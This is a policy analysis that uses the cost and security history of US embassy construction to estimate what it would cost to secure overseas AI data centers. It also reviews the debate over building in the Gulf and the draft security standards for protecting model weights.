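The original budget for the Moscow chancery was $65 million. In 1994 Congress approved $240 million to rebuild it, and by the time the embassy opened in May 2000 the total had passed $370 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The rebuilding started in September 1997 and took 32 months, and armed guards escorted the materials and furniture from Finland. The embassy opened almost 21 years after the cornerstone was laid.

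These figures probably cover different things, so the nearly sixfold difference between them overstates the overrun. The $65 million was for the office building alone, while the $370 million seems to include the housing and the rest of the complex. The State Department had committed $142.9 million to the whole complex by 1987, and adding the $240 million for the rebuild gives $382.9 million, close to the reported total. The rebuild is a better measure of what lax security cost. The government paid almost four times the chancery's original budget, or roughly twice after inflation, mostly to replace the building's top floors.

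The new embassy in Beijing cost $434 million for 500,000 square feet, or about $870 per square foot. Construction took a little over four years, from May 2004 to August 2008, but preparations took much longer. The Washington Times (2008) reported that Clark Randt, the US ambassador, counted 15 years of planning and negotiating with China, but the U.S. Embassy in Beijing dates the first property discussions only to the mid-1990s.

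### How much of an embassy's cost is security

No published figure shows how much of an embassy's price goes to keeping out implants. The best recent evidence is GAO's *Embassy Construction* (2018), an audit of the program that followed the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in Africa. By 2017 the State Department had spent about $24 billion and completed 77 embassies, though it had planned to replace 150 by 2018. GAO attributed the shortfall partly to inflation and partly to unplanned buildings such as office annexes.

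GAO also examined 22 completed projects. They took about 36 months on average, and their contracts ended up costing 6.6 percent more than the original price. Six contracts grew by more than 10 percent, and for five of these GAO gives causes that had little to do with spying:

- In Khartoum the price rose by 68 percent, partly because the Sudanese government held containers of building materials. The department had to end the first contract and start again.
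- Kyiv gained an office annex.
- Monterrey, Mbabane and Vientiane gained living quarters for Marine guards, which is a security cost but a different kind.

However, the 6.6 percent does not measure the cost of construction security, because builders include the cost of known security rules in their bids and the contract figures leave out the department's own spending on guarding the site.

The embassy in Jakarta is a rare case where the security cost of a single component is known. Its designers chose an unusual glass outer wall, and the department's security bureau questioned it after the department had awarded the construction contract in 2012. Redesign work cost $2.2 million and added 180 days. A dedicated facility in the United States to make the wall securely cost $13.3 million, and American installers with security clearances cost another $3 million. The design did not get its security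 certification until 2015. Most of the money went on secure manufacturing, which an ordinary concrete wall might not have needed.

### A budget for one data center

A data center owner has less time to spare than an embassy builder, because AI chips become outdated while they sit in a warehouse, whereas an empty embassy keeps most of its value for years. The Institute for Progress's *Special Compute Zones* explains that AI hardware also costs far more than the electricity it uses, so owners need to run it around the clock. Before the 2026 war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States, according to Just Security.

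The following budget is for a 100-megawatt site and is only as good as its assumptions:

- The site costs $3 billion, based on Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion for 1 gigawatt. That price may leave out some of the chips.
- The building accounts for $1.2 billion of this. CASC (2024), a coalition of academic computing centers, gave a range of $7 million to $12 million per megawatt for a 10-megawatt data center. The budget uses the top of that range, which is dated and comes from a much smaller site.
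- The other $1.8 billion buys computing equipment. It loses its value evenly over four years, or $37.5 million a month, and it has all arrived when any delay begins.
- The building has 20,000 square meters of floor space, including an 800-square-meter core, as in the earlier zoning example.
- Secure construction adds $1,000 per square foot. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the whole cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000. The budget treats the top figure as an extra, because secure work abroad needs imported crews and guarded shipments.
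- The site has 1,000 builders at a time. Each watcher or cleared builder adds $400,000 a year, including housing and travel. This figure is a guess.

The owner has three choices:

1. **Secure everything.** The whole building meets SCIF standards, with three watchers for every ten builders. Construction takes 36 months, like an average embassy.
2. **Secure a core.** Only the core meets SCIF standards. The owner hires 96 watchers and 40 cleared builders, in proportion to the earlier staffing plan for a large campus. Construction takes 24 months.
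3. **Keep the most sensitive work at home.** A US site gets 20 of the 100 megawatts, for training and unreleased models. The overseas site runs only released models, with half the security staff of the second choice. Each site has a secure core and takes 24 months. Splitting the project adds 10 percent to the cost of the US part, where the company's usual vetting costs nothing extra.

| Extra cost in millions of dollars | Secure everything | Secure a core | Sensitive work at home |
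|---|---|---|---|
| Secure construction | 215 | 9 | 17 |
| Watchers and cleared builders | 360 | 109 | 54 |
| Second site | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Equipment losing value during delay | 525 | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 1,100 | 193 | 206 |
| Share of the $3 billion | 37% | 6% | 7% |

Delay accounts for almost half the cost of securing everything. An owner could avoid that cost by ordering the equipment later, which would reduce the three totals to $575 million, $118 million and $131 million, but it would still lose the income from the months when the site is closed. Securing everything would still cost almost five times as much as securing a core.

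The second and third choices differ in cost by $13 million, which is much less than the likely error in the assumptions. The owner therefore can't choose between them on cost, and has to consider what it would lose if the overseas site's security failed. A thief could get unreleased models under the second choice, but only models already on sale under the third.

Also, the second choice is cheap only if the design is ready early. If a late change like the one in Jakarta delayed the opening by six months instead of two, the loss on idle equipment would rise from $75 million to $225 million.

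Securing everything is technically possible. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee plans a 329,000-square-foot data center and support building that will follow the SCIF rules throughout. That is one and a half times the size of the building in the budget. But Oak Ridge is a US government laboratory in the United States, which makes it much easier to arrange cleared workers and guarded deliveries.

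The extra cost could remove the reason for building in the Gulf. Just Security describes an economic model that adds three costs of the war: a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and insurance at 0.5 percent of capital spending a year. With these costs included, returns in the UAE are likely to fall below those in the United States. In the budget above, the delay and the higher construction costs would come to $345 million, plus $15 million a year for insurance. Securing everything would cost $1.1 billion, about three times what the war adds. A US site for frontier models would need some of the same security, so only part of the $1.1 billion is an extra cost of building abroad.

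### The dispute over building in the Gulf

Supporters of Gulf data centers mostly cite competition with China. Soliman (2025), in *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh*, warns that China will quickly fill the gap if the United States turns away from willing partners. There is some evidence that American investment can change a partner's behavior. Microsoft put $1.5 billion into G42 in 2024, and the deal pushed G42 to cut its ties with Huawei, according to War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025).

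A War on the Rocks article supports such deals only under strict conditions. Frontier model weights would stay in protected hardware, US auditors could review every access, and computing capacity would automatically shrink if banned companies or people got involved. These conditions look weaker now than in October 2025. Physical attacks can defeat some of the protected hardware, and the UAE no longer needs the export licenses through which the US could have imposed the other conditions. American cloud companies can still write those conditions into their own contracts.

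Others, including Konstantin Pilz, whom Transformer interviewed in 2024, think model weights are much harder to protect abroad. Just Security argues that the US government has less visibility, legal authority and freedom to act in the Gulf. The Institute for Progress wants the most advanced systems built in the United States, where American intelligence and security agencies can help protect them, but concedes that the US power system is not ready for clusters of several gigawatts. Brookings notes that some US counties have already stopped approving new data centers.

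The warnings about theft are expert judgments, since nobody has published a comparison of thefts at domestic and foreign sites. They are still plausible, because an owner has less control over workers and customs abroad.

The two sides are partly talking about different assets. Soliman's argument requires American chips and services in the Gulf, but not unreleased models. Pilz's warning about theft is strongest for those models. A company could therefore accept both arguments and keep its sensitive work in the United States.

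That would leave a disagreement about the chips. Pilz also pointed out that a host could rent computing power to Chinese customers, or train models and send them to China, without stealing anything. The July rule made this easier by ending the license conditions that had limited remote access from China. Securing the building would not stop the chips' owner from doing either.

Brookings takes neither side and asks which assets and workloads can go in which countries, and under what conditions. This is a better question than whether to build abroad at all, because the answer can differ between a training site in Abu Dhabi and a site in Canada that only answers users' queries. In August 2026, Brookings announced nine months of further papers on the question. Google.org funds the project and is the charitable arm of Google, which has its own Saudi partnership.

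### What a secure building cannot prevent

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. The strikes damaged the structures and cut power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage, according to Brookings. Iranian state media claimed Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE were still offline in July, when Iranian missiles hit its Bahrain data centers again, Just Security reported. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had also threatened Stargate UAE in a video.

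No rule about builders or materials would have stopped these attacks. Reinforced buildings, underground halls, drone jamming and air defenses might help, but Brookings warns that they are expensive and may fail against sustained drone swarms or attacks on the power supply. Burying a small core would cost much less than burying the accelerator halls, but most of the expensive equipment is in the halls. War on the Rocks recommends moving work automatically to data centers in allied countries. This would keep services running if those data centers had spare chips, which are costly to leave idle.

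An attack can also undo earlier security work. Firefighters and repair crews need to get in quickly, the walls are open again, and damaged servers may still contain secrets. The owner then has to secure a construction site that already holds models, and should decide beforehand who will escort the crews and which machines to destroy.

Seizure and host pressure are harder to plan for. A host that seizes a data center gets the chips, even if encryption protects the models. A host can also apply pressure without entering the building. Sudan delayed construction of a US embassy by holding containers, and a host could similarly hold a data center's spare parts or refuse visas to its security staff. Heavy spending on security may strengthen the host's position, because the owner can't take a secure building with it when it leaves.

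### Other places for the work

A site in an allied country such as Canada or Britain would be much farther from Iranian drones than one in the Gulf, and the local security services already cooperate closely with American ones. But Brookings notes that even close allies have their own laws on access to data, which may conflict with US interests. Gulf investors can also fund data centers outside the region. MGX, an investor from Abu Dhabi, is backing one in Paris for the French AI company Mistral, according to Just Security.

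**US military bases.** The SCIF specifications cover bases abroad, where American forces control the gate and can provide guards. The idea of putting a private data center on a base is inferred from those rules and is not a published proposal. Many bases would lack the land and power for a 100-megawatt data center. A base is also an obvious target, and Iran's stated reason for attacking Bahrain suggests that closer ties to the US military would increase the risk of attack.

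**Less sensitive models abroad.** The third choice in the budget is to run only less sensitive models abroad, which still lets a company answer users' queries from nearby. Companies that need to run a more sensitive model overseas could consider the design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by one-way data links. RAND believes such sites are possible with today's technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because they would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. They would suit a government customer abroad better than a cloud service with millions of users.

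### Published proposals

The published AI proposal closest to embassy rules is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and security specialists, released the first draft in March. Security Level 5 (SL5) means protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable spy agencies. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

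The draft would apply a subset of the SCIF rules to every area with network access to protected models or secrets. These areas would have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against compromising emanations, and double doors that stop anyone from following another person in. At least two authorized people would have to be present at all times. Inside, separate enclaves would hold the model weights, with a physical limit on outgoing data. Because these rules would also cover accelerator halls that run protected models, the draft is closer to securing the whole data center than only a core.

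The draft's section on construction describes the finished walls but has no rules on the builders' nationality or supervision. An owner could add such rules from the full SCIF specifications. The draft also leaves open how to vet non-Americans and staff at foreign offices, which is one of the hardest problems for a site in the Gulf.

The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it started with construction and hardware because companies can't add them at short notice. At the UAE's prewar pace, construction of a data center opening in late 2028 needs to start around the end of 2026.

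Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, presented a more specific version called AI705 in July, according to a workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the US agency for technical standards. AI705 adapts the SCIF directive to secure work areas and emanations at frontier data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) had found that existing data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against emanations outside classified sites.

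NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers only the computing systems. It leaves the building, perimeter, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a separate initiative. Embassy experience is most useful for these excluded areas.

### Who would certify and pay

Under the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager would certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The Moscow project gives reason for doubt because its managers put the schedule ahead of inspection. A security officer whose employer is losing $37.5 million a month on idle equipment would face similar pressure. An outside certifier would be safer, particularly one with access to intelligence about the host country.

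*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, proposes that NIST write a standard with the defense and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and industry. Governments could then make it a condition of purchases and export approvals. In the UAE, purchases now offer more leverage than export approvals. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that earlier voluntary NIST guidance became mandatory for government contractors. A company that wanted federal customers might therefore have to meet the standard, although the contract might not cover its overseas sites.

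IAPS expects companies to spend too little on security, because some of the harm from a theft would fall on national security and their competitors. This is an argument for some public funding. The Institute for Progress's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach Security Level 5. The host country is a poor source of funds for the core, since whoever pays for a building usually expects to choose the builder.

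In 2005 the US government decided that nearly 30 agencies with staff in embassies should help pay for new ones, according to GAO. The State Department argued that agencies would then look more closely at whether they needed each overseas post. An AI company could similarly charge its own teams and large customers for space in a secure hall abroad, though this is an inference from the embassy program, not a published proposal. A research team that had to pay the full price for that space might decide to keep its unreleased model at home.
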